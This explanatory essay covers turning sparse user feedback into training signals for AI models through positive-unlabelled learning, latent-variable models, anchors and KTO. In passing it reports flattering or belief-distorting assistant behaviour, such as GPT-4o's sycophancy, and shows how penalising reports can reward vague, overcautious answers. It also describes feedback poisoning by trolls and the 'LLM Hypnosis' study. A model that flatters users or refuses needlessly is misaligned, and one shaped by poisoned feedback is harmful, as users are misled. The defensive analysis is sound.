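| Harmful | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 50 | 994,950 | 995,000 |
| Total | 150 | 999,850 | 1,000,000 |

A report raises the chance that a response is harmful from 0.5% to about 67%, but the absence of a report lowers it only to 0.49%. A developer who labelled every unreported response as harmless would mislabel 4,900 of the 5,000 harmful ones. A classifier trained on those labels would give even the worst response only about a 2% chance of being labelled harmful, so at the usual cutoff of 50% it would pass every response.

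Statisticians call this problem *learning from positive and unlabelled examples*. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied it for biology databases that list proteins of a certain kind but not the proteins that don't belong. Their method requires every labelled example to be a true positive, so the developer must first have reviewers remove the 50 mistaken reports.

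Let $y = 1$ mean that a response is harmful, and $s = 1$ that reviewers upheld a report about it. Elkan and Noto assume that every harmful response has the same chance $c$ of an upheld report, whatever its content $x$:

$$P(s=1 \mid x, y=1) = c$$

Since harmless responses never have upheld reports, $P(s=1 \mid x) = c \, P(y=1 \mid x)$, and therefore

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{P(s=1 \mid x)}{c}$$

The developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict upheld reports and divides its output by $c$, which is 0.02 here. If the classifier gives a response a 1.2% chance of an upheld report, the response has a 60% chance of being harmful.

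The developer can estimate $c$ by averaging the classifier's predictions over upheld reports that it didn't train on. These responses are all harmful, so each prediction should be close to $c$ if harm is clear from the text. Elkan and Noto tested this on artificial data in which they had labelled a random 20% of the positives, and they estimated that share as 19.3% from 20 labelled examples. In the assistant's case, $c$ is 0.02, so dividing the 100 upheld reports by $c$ recovers the 5,000 harmful responses.

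An unreported response can then enter the training data twice, once as harmful and once as harmless, with weights that add up to 1. If $g$ is the predicted chance of an upheld report, the weight on the harmful copy is

$$w = \frac{1-c}{c} \cdot \frac{g}{1-g}$$

For the response with $g = 0.012$, this is 0.595. Silence has moved the estimate from 60% to 59.5%.

If the developer only wants to rank responses by how likely they are to be harmful, the uncorrected classifier ranks them correctly, because dividing by a constant doesn't change their order. But this holds only if $c$ is constant, and *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that labelled examples may be the more obvious ones.

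Suppose the 5,000 harmful responses are 1,000 insults and 4,000 wrong medicine doses. Users report 8% of the insults and 0.5% of the wrong doses, which gives 80 and 20 upheld reports. The overall rate is still 2%. Dividing each count by 0.02 gives an estimate of 4,000 insults and 1,000 wrong doses, the reverse of the true counts. The total is correct, so checking it wouldn't expose the mistake, and the developer would spend most of its effort on preventing insults.

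Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, propose a weaker assumption, that labelling is random among examples that share certain attributes. The developer could then use a separate reporting rate for each kind of harm, but would need estimates of those rates. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods either need such estimates or make very restrictive assumptions. An audit set of 10,000 responses would contain about 10 insults and 40 wrong doses. Reviewing it would take experts a lot of work and give only rough estimates, but these would be enough to show that wrong doses are more common.

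### Harms that nobody reports

Some harms are almost never reported, so scaling up the number of reports can't show how often they occur. A patient who trusts a wrong dose, for example, doesn't report it. Some users even gave a thumbs-up to conversations in which Claude had apparently led them to a false belief.

Whether other people notice a problem can depend on how well it suits social media. GPT-4o's flattery affected almost everyone and made for funny screenshots. Around the same time, Reddit threads described people who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI to these reports. They suspect that likes and retweets had shown how widespread the flattery was, while the Reddit posts seemed like individual stories. They acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix, since OpenAI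 could reverse the flattery by restoring an older model. A report about weeks of conversation is also hard to use for training, because there may be no single response to label as bad.

Groups of users may also report at different rates. Suppose English and Spanish speakers receive the same number of harmful responses, but the reporting form is in English, so English speakers report 2% of theirs and Spanish speakers report 0.5%. A developer who counted reports would conclude that the English responses were four times as harmful. Real products have similar barriers. Google requires people to sign in before giving feedback on a Gemini response, and users with school accounts can't add comments, so reviewers learn less from students' complaints.

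Dai and colleagues list how to detect unequal reporting rates as an open research question, but breaking reports down by group can help. Doctors first identified heart inflammation after Covid vaccination as a general problem. Later analysis of reports to VAERS, the US system for collecting suspected vaccine side effects, suggested that the added risk was limited to younger men. An AI developer would need to compare each group's reports with the number of responses that group receives, and would still need an audit to separate differences in harm from differences in reporting.

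### What the category leaves out

Report forms limit what people can express. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) calls the flag, social media's version of a report, "a thin form of communication". In one case, Facebook users flagged a photo of two men kissing as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologized after critics pointed out that photos of straight couples stayed up. The category made the users' objection look like a rule violation. On Flickr, users could complain only that a photo had the wrong rating, even if they thought it shouldn't be on the site at all.

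AI products have similarly broad categories. Gemini offers "Offensive / Unsafe" as a single reason, and OpenAI directs people who want to report a ChatGPT response to "Safety or Legal concern". Someone who dislikes a crude joke and someone who has spotted a dangerous dose could both choose "Offensive / Unsafe". If the developer trains on the category alone, the model can't learn which response was worse. Asking separately whether the response was false, dangerous, offensive or illegal would help, as would a comment box for anything else.

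### Coordinated and bad-faith reports

People also file reports to serve their own interests. Crawford and Gillespie describe "Operation Smackdown", a campaign that began in 2007 among bloggers who objected to pro-Muslim videos on YouTube. The organizers published instructions and lists of targets, and had supporters flag the videos as promoting terrorism. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, suspects in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that some firms keep filing abusive notices because they earn money for each one, valid or not.

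In the million-response example, a campaign that added 1,000 false reports would cut the share of correct reports from 67% to 9%. Reviewers could still find the 100 correct ones, but they would have to read nearly eight times as many reports to do so. Most AI conversations are private, so campaigners can't all flag the same response as they would a video, but they can report every answer they get on a topic.

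The damage is worse if false feedback reaches training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that malicious feedback from one ordinary user can change a model's behavior for everyone. Developers should therefore limit how much any one account can influence training, check factual claims before they enter the data, and test the new model on the topics the feedback covered.

Developers can also give more weight to reports from people with a good record of reporting. Point de Contact, a French organization with official "trusted flagger" status, sent platforms 29,640 notifications in 2025, and Better Internet for Kids reports that 97% of them led to removal. The rate is high partly because specialists choose clear violations, and platforms may also defer to the organization's status.

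Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tried to use the feedback itself to work out which users to trust. They trained a small classifier on 200 messages that users had labelled safe or unsafe, about ten per user. In the main test, half the users were simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

To find the trolls, the researchers divided the data into parts. For each part, they trained a classifier on all the others and compared its predictions with the users' labels. They could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, remove every label from users who disagreed too often, or do both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean data.

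| Method | No trolls | Half trolls | Half trolls who mark subtle harm as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove trolls' data with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked best against ordinary trolls, who are usually repeat offenders but also give some correct labels. All three filters made things worse when the trolls submitted only hard-to-recognize harmful messages and marked them all as safe. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of this kind, so the classifier had no basis for identifying the trolls' labels as wrong. Users who welcome harmful responses could produce a similar pattern without malice.

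The trolls were artificial and made up half of all users, which is probably far more than most products face. Ju and colleagues also tested 81 real conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3, but there they were looking for bad messages rather than bad feedback. Judging a message together with the user's other messages again worked better than judging it alone.

A serious weakness of using such a filter on reports is that it treats people as trustworthy when they agree with the classifier, and the first person to report a new kind of harm will probably disagree with it. The filter can also misclassify honest users as trolls. In the main test, only 54% of the examples that the combined method removed should have been removed. A safer measure of trust is the share of a person's earlier reports that reviewers upheld. The developer should use it to decide which reports to read first, but not to justify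 ignoring serious ones.

Privacy rules can make it hard to keep such records. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. A developer who does the same would have to calculate each person's trust score before removing the ID and pass on only the score.

### Reward, constraint or test case

After reviewers uphold a report, the developer must decide how to use it. The obvious choice is to make it part of the reward, and X (formerly Twitter) does something similar when it ranks posts. Social Media Today reports that X's code gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report the post, so one report doesn't cancel 468 likes. The weight on reports has to be large because reports are rare.

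A reward like this could make an assistant bland. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to drink alcohol with a certain medicine. A frank, correct answer has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.05% chance of a report from someone who thinks the subject inappropriate. With X's weights, it scores $0.5 \times 0.10 - 234 \times 0.0005 = -0.067$. A vague answer that tells the user to ask a doctor has a 3% chance of a like and no chance of a report, so it scores 0.015 and training would favor it.

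Counting only upheld reports would reduce the problem, but people rarely report an answer for being useless, so the penalty would still fall mainly on risky answers. Crawford and Gillespie noticed the same gap on social media, where users have no flag for content that is troubling but worth keeping. A developer who rewards the absence of reports therefore needs a separate measure of helpfulness, such as the checks Meta's annotators made for false refusals.

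A hard constraint instead forbids a certain kind of response, however well it scores otherwise. OpenAI comes close to this with reports of unreliable websites, which may lead its staff to apply filters that keep ChatGPT from relying on those sites. The shop could similarly block any email whose refund period differs from the policy. Such a filter works immediately, without retraining, and blocks a false promise however charming the email is. Developers can also build constraints into training itself. But a program or a reviewer must be able to check the rule, which is much easier for "match the refund policy" than for "don't encourage delusions." Mistakes are also serious, because a block based on unreviewed reports would let a campaign remove a whole subject from the assistant's answers.

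Using reports as a source of test cases avoids most of these problems. The developer can write a test from one upheld report without knowing how many similar failures went unreported. The shop could use the employee's report to write fifty requests for refund emails, with different products and policies, and require each new version of the assistant to state the refund period correctly. Rejected reports can become tests too, so that a new version doesn't pass by avoiding frank answers. The tests will still miss harms that nobody reports, so the developer also needs audits.

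Developers should also look for patterns across reports. Dai and colleagues compare VAERS, whose staff watch for unusually frequent side effects, with a US database of consumer complaints about financial companies. The agency that runs it forwards each complaint to the company, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaint data, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from insights in it.

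An AI developer can use the number of reports as a warning, even though the lack of a report on a single response reveals almost nothing about that response. If a new version raised the share of harmful responses from 0.5% to 0.7%, the expected number of reports per million responses would rise from 150 to 190, a difference of about two standard errors. News coverage could cause the same increase without any change in the model, so the developer should read the new reports before withdrawing the version.

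For most developers, the best first use of reports is as test cases, followed by constraints where the rule is easy to check. Upheld reports can also contribute to the reward, but they are too rare and too one-sided to be the main target. Reports may be more useful as an anchor for interpreting more common signals, which is how Milli and colleagues used Twitter's "See less often" button.

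## Using one trusted signal to interpret the others

A developer can use every signal by treating each one as evidence about the intended quality, which can't be observed directly. When a user gives a response a thumbs-up and then regenerates it, the developer compares how often good and bad responses get that combination. If good responses get it twice as often, the combination is modest evidence that this response is good.

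Statisticians call this a *latent variable model* because the variable of interest is latent, or hidden. The main difficulty is working out how reliable each signal is without correct answers to check it against.

### Doctors who disagree

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for medical records, where doctors may describe the same patient differently and nobody knows who is right. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyzes one of the earlier paper's data sets, in which anaesthetists used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery.

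The method estimates each patient's true category and an error table for each doctor. The table shows how often the doctor gives each rating to patients in each true category. A cautious doctor's table might show that she rates 30% of healthy patients as slightly unwell but almost never rates a sick one as healthy.

1. Guess each patient's true category, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Count how common each category is, and how often each doctor gives each rating to patients in it.
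3. Use these counts to recalculate the probability that each patient belongs to each category.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. A patient who is 70% likely to be healthy now counts as 0.7 of a healthy patient and 0.3 of a sick one.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If $\pi_k$ is the share of patients in category $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the probability that doctor $j$ gives rating $y$ to a patient in that category, then

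$$P(\text{category } k \mid \text{ratings}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

The inferred label can differ from the majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three annotators put an item in category 1, but only 20% of items belong there and the annotator who disagrees is the most accurate of the three. Multiplying each category's prevalence by the probabilities of the three annotators' labels gives $0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 \approx 0.010$ for category 1 and $0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.077$ for category 2, so the probability of category 1 is only 11%.

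A developer can apply the same method to feedback signals instead of doctors. An inaccurate signal can still be useful if its errors are predictable. If users regenerate 30% of bad responses and 10% of good ones, a regeneration triples the odds that the response is bad, even though users don't regenerate most bad responses. A signal that appears equally often on good and bad responses doesn't change those odds.

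Pullin and colleagues note that the method often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable. In a small log, it might estimate that users never report a good response. They address this by starting with a weak prior for each rater, equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings at 60% accuracy. The method also sorts items into fixed classes, while the quality of an email varies by degree. *AGORA* (2026), which combines scores from language models acting as judges, shows that the Dawid-Skene model is misspecified in that case and proposes an alternative for continuous quality.

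### Measuring accuracy without correct answers

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) extended this idea from people to rules. Experts write short programs, called labelling functions, that each label some examples and skip the rest. For a spam filter, one function could label an email as spam if it contains a link, and another could label it as safe if the sender is in the user's contacts. The shop could write "good if the user copied the draft" and "bad if the refund period differs from the policy".

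In the simplest version, source $i$ labels an example with probability $\beta_i$ and gets the label right with probability $\alpha_i$. The developer finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed pattern of labels most probable. This can work without knowing the correct answers because accurate sources agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do.

With three sources the developer can do the calculation by hand. Suppose good and bad responses are equally common, and the sources make their mistakes independently. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $\alpha_1\alpha_2 + (1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)$. If $a = 2\alpha - 1$ measures how far a source is above chance, this simplifies to

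$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = a_1 a_2$$

For illustration, let sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of responses, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

$$a_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So $a_1$ is 0.8 and source 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for source 2 and 70% for source 3.

Ratner and colleagues compared their method, data programming, with earlier systems that ranked the labelling functions by priority and used the first one that gave a label, which resembles choosing a target signal. With the same functions, data programming raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 2.3 points across three tasks of extracting facts from text. The functions needed to overlap on only a small share of the examples. In the news task, 1.4% of the examples, or about 95,000, had more than one label.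 *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) later turned the method into a general tool, and models trained with it came within an average of 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

The simplest version doesn't fit user feedback well. It assumes that the chance of a label, $\beta_i$, is the same for good and bad examples, so silence carries no information. But users leave feedback selectively, and a report can only label a response as bad. A developer should use the more general version in the same paper, which lets the chance of a label depend on the true class.

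### Counting one reaction twice

Both methods multiply probabilities as if the sources were *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the developer knows whether a response is good, one source's mistakes don't help predict another's. Signals from the same user about the same response will often violate this assumption.

Suppose a draft is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good draft is three times as likely as a bad one to get a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up raises the odds to 3 to 1, a 75% chance that the draft is good. The employee also writes "Perfect, thanks!", which is again three times as likely after a good draft. If the two signals are independent, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both record the same pleasure at the friendly tone, the message adds nothing and the chance is still 75%. (The numbers are illustrative.)

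The correct calculation asks how much more likely the message is after a good draft *among drafts that already have a thumbs-up*:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{vote} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{vote} \mid \text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{thanks} \mid \text{vote, good})}{P(\text{thanks} \mid \text{vote, bad})}$$

The last ratio is 3 if the signals are independent and 1 if one simply duplicates the other. If it is 1.5, the result is 82%. The error from assuming independence grows as the product logs more kinds of reaction. If five reactions all reflected the same good mood, counting each as independent would give odds of 243 to 1.

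Ratner and colleagues let experts declare how labelling functions are related, for instance that two are near-duplicates or that one corrects another's errors. Declaring these relationships improved the F1 score by 2.3 points on a task of finding disease names in text. An assistant's developer could similarly declare that users' thanks and thumbs-up votes tend to duplicate each other.

### When every source has the same bias

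Declaring links helps when some of the signals share errors. If all of them do, their agreement can't reveal it.

The same agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% could also arise if the three sources were thumbs votes, copying and thanks, and all three responded only to how friendly a draft is, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The method would then give them the same high accuracies as before. But if friendliness is unrelated to whether the refund period is correct, each signal would be right about the refund period only half the time. The calculation measures how well the sources track something they have in common, which may not be the quality the developer intended.

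Adding one accurate source doesn't fix this. A program that checks the refund period against the policy would agree with each of the other three sources on half the drafts, as a coin toss would. The method would therefore estimate the program's accuracy at 50% and give it no weight.

The agreement rates don't determine whether the sources are usually right or usually wrong, because the fit is equally good if $a_1$ is −0.8 and the signs of the other two are reversed. The developer has to assume that most of the sources are better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that with too many adversarial annotators, the Dawid-Skene model can't separate true labels from false ones.

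Language models on a panel can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method was slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote of the models on this data set (70.7% against 72.0%), but slightly more accurate on a different reasoning task. The human majority isn't always right either, since some of the sentences were ambiguous.

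Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten judges, made by prompting each of five open models in two ways, had an average correlation between two judges' errors of $\bar\rho = 0.21$, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. More accurate models weren't more independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. User signals may behave differently from language models, but signals that come from one person's reading of one response have an obvious reason to share errors.

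Links between sources are also hard to find from the data alone. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four medical tests, two of which shared errors. They fitted a model that wrongly assumed independence, then used common statistical checks to look for the linked pair. The checks found it only 10–12% of the time and wrongly identified the two unrelated tests as the linked pair 50–65% of the time. The model also overestimated the share of sick patients the linked tests caught, typically by about 9 percentage points, because it treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

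*Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) gives more reason for optimism. It describes an algorithm that automatically finds links between labelling functions, and reports better results on real tasks when the model includes them. But no method of this kind can expose an error that all the sources share, because such an error looks just like the hidden variable. A developer needs information from outside the pattern of agreement, such as the small set of trusted examples that Hossain and colleagues recommend, or an anchor.

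### How an anchor works

Milli and colleagues wanted to estimate whether Twitter users valued the items the platform recommended. They represented value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and chose one observed behavior as the anchor. The designer must know in advance how likely an item is to be valuable if a user gave the anchor feedback. This probability is close to zero for strong negative feedback.

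The designer also draws a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. For example, value influences whether a user opens an item, and opening it influences whether the user replies. The method requires three assumptions.

1. *The anchor responds to value.* Whatever else the user did, valuable and worthless items have different chances of receiving the anchor.
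2. *The anchor influences nothing else in the network.* This is usually reasonable because strong feedback tends to be the last thing a user does. It would fail if an assistant automatically wrote a new version after each report.
3. *The anchor is equally trustworthy whatever led up to it.* Some behaviors, such as reading an item closely, make a user more likely to give the feedback. Among items that received the feedback, the share of valuable ones must not depend on those behaviors.

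An illustrative version for an assistant shows how the argument works. Suppose reviewers discard mistaken reports, so only bad responses have upheld ones, and users report 4% of bad responses. Of every 1,000 responses that users copy, 10 have upheld reports. If $g$ of the 1,000 are good and $b$ are bad, then

$$g + b = 1000, \qquad 0 \times g + 0.04 \times b = 10$$

So $b$ is 250, and 25% of copied responses are bad. If 30 of every 1,000 regenerated responses have upheld reports, the same equations give a $b$ of 750, so 75% of regenerated responses are bad.

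The assumption that the anchor responds to value ensures that the two reporting rates, 0 and 4%, differ. If users reported good and bad responses equally often, the developer could not use the report count to infer how many were bad, and the equations would have no unique solution. Because the anchor is also assumed to influence nothing else, and no arrow runs from copying to reporting, the developer can use the same 4% for copied responses as for others.

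However, the causal diagram may well need an arrow from regeneration to reporting. Users who ask for another version have probably read the original closely, so they may notice more errors and report them more often. If they report 8% of bad responses, 30 reports imply only 375 bad responses, and the estimated share of regenerated responses that are bad falls from 75% to 37.5%. At a reporting rate of 12%, the estimate would be 25%, the same as for copied responses, so regeneration would no longer indicate a worse response than copying does.

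The developer can't calculate the 8% from the reports alone, because a high report count could mean more bad responses or more diligent reporters. The developer also needs an outside estimate of how many bad responses the group contains. Assuming the anchor is equally trustworthy in every group, the developer can then work out how many of the reported responses are bad and divide that number by the outside estimate to get the rate. This assumption holds automatically for upheld reports, since all of them concern bad responses.

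An audit of regenerated responses could supply the outside estimate. It would answer the question about regeneration directly, and the reporting rate it produces could also be applied to groups too small to audit. For example, suppose that 1.6% of the responses users regenerated but later went back and copied have upheld reports. If 8% of bad responses get upheld reports, then 20% of the responses in that group are bad.

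When the anchor never appears on good items, the calculation reduces to

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{P(\text{anchor} \mid \text{behavior})}{P(\text{anchor} \mid \text{bad, lead-up})}$$

where the lead-up is whatever made the user more likely to give the feedback. This has the same form as Elkan and Noto's correction for sparse reports. The difference is that the anchor method uses the user's other behavior instead of the response's text, and allows the reporting rate to vary with the lead-up.

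### "See less often" on Twitter

Milli and colleagues applied the method to notifications that Twitter's algorithms chose to send, using three days of data on millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that no user who clicked it valued the notification. They also assumed that half of all notifications were valuable. They argue that this second assumption doesn't matter much because it only rescales the results, which is reasonable for ranking notifications. It matters more to a developer who wants to know what share of responses is bad. In the example with reports, if bad responses were half as common as the developer assumed, the true reporting rate would be 8% instead of 4%, and both percentages would halve.

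For behaviors that lead up to the anchor, such as opening a notification, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that none of the random notifications were valuable and that half of the chosen ones were. If users opened 2% of the random ones and 6% of the chosen ones, for example, they must have opened 10% of the valuable ones, because $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 6\%$. The researchers call this a rough heuristic. An algorithm trained to attract clicks would raise the open rate for chosen notifications without sending anything more valuable.

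They then fitted three networks. The simplest treated all behaviors as independent given whether the user valued the notification. Another added the steps the app requires, such as opening a notification before replying. The full network also had arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often". Users didn't have to open a notification before using that button, but in the data they were more likely to use it if they had. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given one behavior.

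| Behavior | All independent | Required steps only | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opted out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicked it in the notifications tab | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | −0.37 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched a video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favorited | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
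| Stayed on the tweet over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

A probability can't be negative, so the results from the independence model indicate that its assumptions are badly wrong. The −1.19 for clicks implies that users chose "See less often" about 4.4 times as often on notifications they had clicked as on notifications in general. If half of all notifications are worthless, the model implies that users choose this option on worthless ones at twice the average rate. A rate of 4.4 times the average would then require 219% of clicked notifications to be worthless. The rate is probably so high because people who click on a notification learn enough to reject it.

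Adding the required steps removed most of the negative numbers, but most behaviors still lowered the probability of value from its starting point of 0.5. Watching a video appeared to be a sign of dislike. Only the full network gave sensible results, with every behavior except opting out raising the probability that the notification was valuable.

The full network also learned distinctions that a fixed weight for each behavior would miss. A long session in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from the home screen (0.91) but not if they had clicked it in the notifications tab (0.64). In the second case the user was already in the app, so the notification probably didn't cause the long session.

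These results are encouraging, but weaker evidence than the table suggests. The researchers judged the networks by whether the numbers matched their expectations, and added the last arrows after the earlier numbers looked wrong. They didn't check the estimates against a survey of what users valued. In the full network, the figures for clicking and opening are inputs to the method, taken from the comparison of random and chosen notifications. It also isn't obvious that staying on a tweet for 20 seconds should be better evidence of value than retweeting it.

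### Which signal deserves the role

Milli and colleagues considered using Twitter's "Favorite" button as a positive anchor but rejected it because people also favorite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. An anchor has to mean almost the same thing every time, since the method uses it to interpret every other signal. If 30% of favorites were bookmarks or ways to end a conversation, a model trained to treat every favorite as a sign of value would learn to rate highly whatever people bookmark.

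A thumbs-up on an assistant's response has the same weakness. The employee gave hers because she liked the tone, and a model anchored on such votes would give more weight to other signals that tended to accompany a pleasant tone. The added mathematics would not remove the problem of shared bias.

Upheld reports are a better choice because someone has checked them, but they only cover failures that users notice and report. If users report insults more readily than wrong medicine doses, a behavior that often accompanies wrong doses will look safer than it is. Each kind of failure therefore needs its own anchor and reporting rate. For the refund period, the policy check is a better anchor than any user signal.

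### Separating watching, reacting and liking

So far there has been one hidden variable, good or bad. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) splits it into three for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Suppose three people watch a video to the end. One scrolls on, one clicks "like" and one clicks "dislike". Watch time is the same for all three, and the number of clicks is the same for the person who liked the video and the one who disliked it.

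Their model therefore estimates *consumption* (how much of the video the person watches), *activity* (how readily the person reacts at all) and *valence* (whether the reaction is positive or negative). The developers decide in advance which of these hidden factors can influence which signals. Consumption explains watching, while activity and valence together explain likes, dislikes and survey answers. Without these restrictions, the model could mix the three factors together, and they would no longer have distinct meanings.

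A separate part of the model, the baseline, predicts each signal from the video's length, the viewer's habits and the session, without knowing how well the video suits the viewer. The hidden factors then explain what is left. For signal $k$, the prediction is

$$\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \text{baseline}_k + \text{advantage}_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the signal. Take one viewer who likes 20% of videos and another who likes 1%. If a video has an advantage of 1 for both, the predicted chance of a like is about 40% for one viewer and 2.7% for the other. The model regards the video as equally appealing to both, while a system that ranked videos by the raw chance of a like would see a huge difference.

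The researchers compared the new model's predictions with those of the system it replaced. The last three rows of the table show the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out the videos that got the reaction.

| Signal | Old system | New model | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time (typical error) | 24.47 | 23.35 | lower |
| Finishing the video | 0.690 | 0.672 | higher |
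| Like | 0.252 | 0.319 | higher |
| Dislike | 0.0038 | 0.0054 | higher |

The new model was slightly worse at predicting who would finish a video. Chang and colleagues say this is because the old system relied on people finishing short videos more often, and point out that the new model did slightly better on videos over a minute long. That is a fair defense, because a model of preference shouldn't be credited for predictions that come from video length.

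In a 14-day live test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, with no notable change in the measures the company monitors for harm. The final ranking uses consumption and valence but not activity, because a tendency to react isn't evidence of liking something.

The paper doesn't explain how YouTube measures enjoyment or give a margin of error for the gain. The test also compared two complete systems, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the three factors. Liked and disliked videos differed most in valence, as intended, in three separately trained versions of the model. This suggests the result is stable, but it isn't surprising, since the developers had trained the model to predict likes and dislikes from valence.

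An assistant's developer could use the same design. The model would estimate consumption from reading time and further messages, and the baseline would account for users who vote on everything. But the refund email would still get a high valence score, because the employee did like it. To detect the false promise, the model would need a separate factor for correctness, which the developer would connect to the policy check and upheld reports but not to thumbs votes.

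## Turning the choice into a training objective

After deciding what each signal is evidence of, a developer still has to choose a *loss*, the number that training minimizes. A badly matched loss can undo that decision, for instance by treating a half-corrected email as an ideal answer.

| Feedback | Suitable training | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A reply the user wrote herself, or an edit that a reviewer has checked | Imitation | The whole text is worth copying |
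| A partial edit, or one version kept out of several | A loss for pairs or choices | The chosen text is better than the others, and may still be poor |
| A vote, an acceptance or an upheld report | A loss for single labels | The label means the same thing each time |
| A star rating | A loss for ordered categories | More stars are better, but the steps can differ in size |

### Learning from single votes with KTO

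Most product feedback is about a single response, but DPO needs a comparison between two. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which works with feedback on single responses. Williams and colleagues later used this method on simulated votes. It draws on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people compare an outcome with a reference point, care less about each further gain, and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

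KTO applies this to changes in probability. Let

$$r = \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

so that $r$ measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of that change over the responses the model now writes. The loss is

$$\lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\right] \text{ for a good response}, \qquad \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\right] \text{ for a bad one}$$

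where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples count.

Take an email with a thumbs-up, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda_D = 1$. At the start both $r$ and $z_0$ are zero and the loss is 0.5. If training raises $r$ to 5 while $z_0$ rises only to 1, the loss falls to 0.40. If the model got there by making all its emails gushing, and $z_0$ rose to 5 as well, the loss would be back at 0.5. The model makes progress only by learning what sets the good email apart. (Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so the researchers estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt.)

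KTO also gives little weight to labels that look wrong. When $\beta(r - z_0)$ is −5 for a response labeled good, the example's gradient weight is less than 3% of its maximum. In DPO, a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order by the same margin gets 99% of the maximum weight. KTO therefore learns little from many accidental clicks, but it can also neglect a difficult example whose label is correct.

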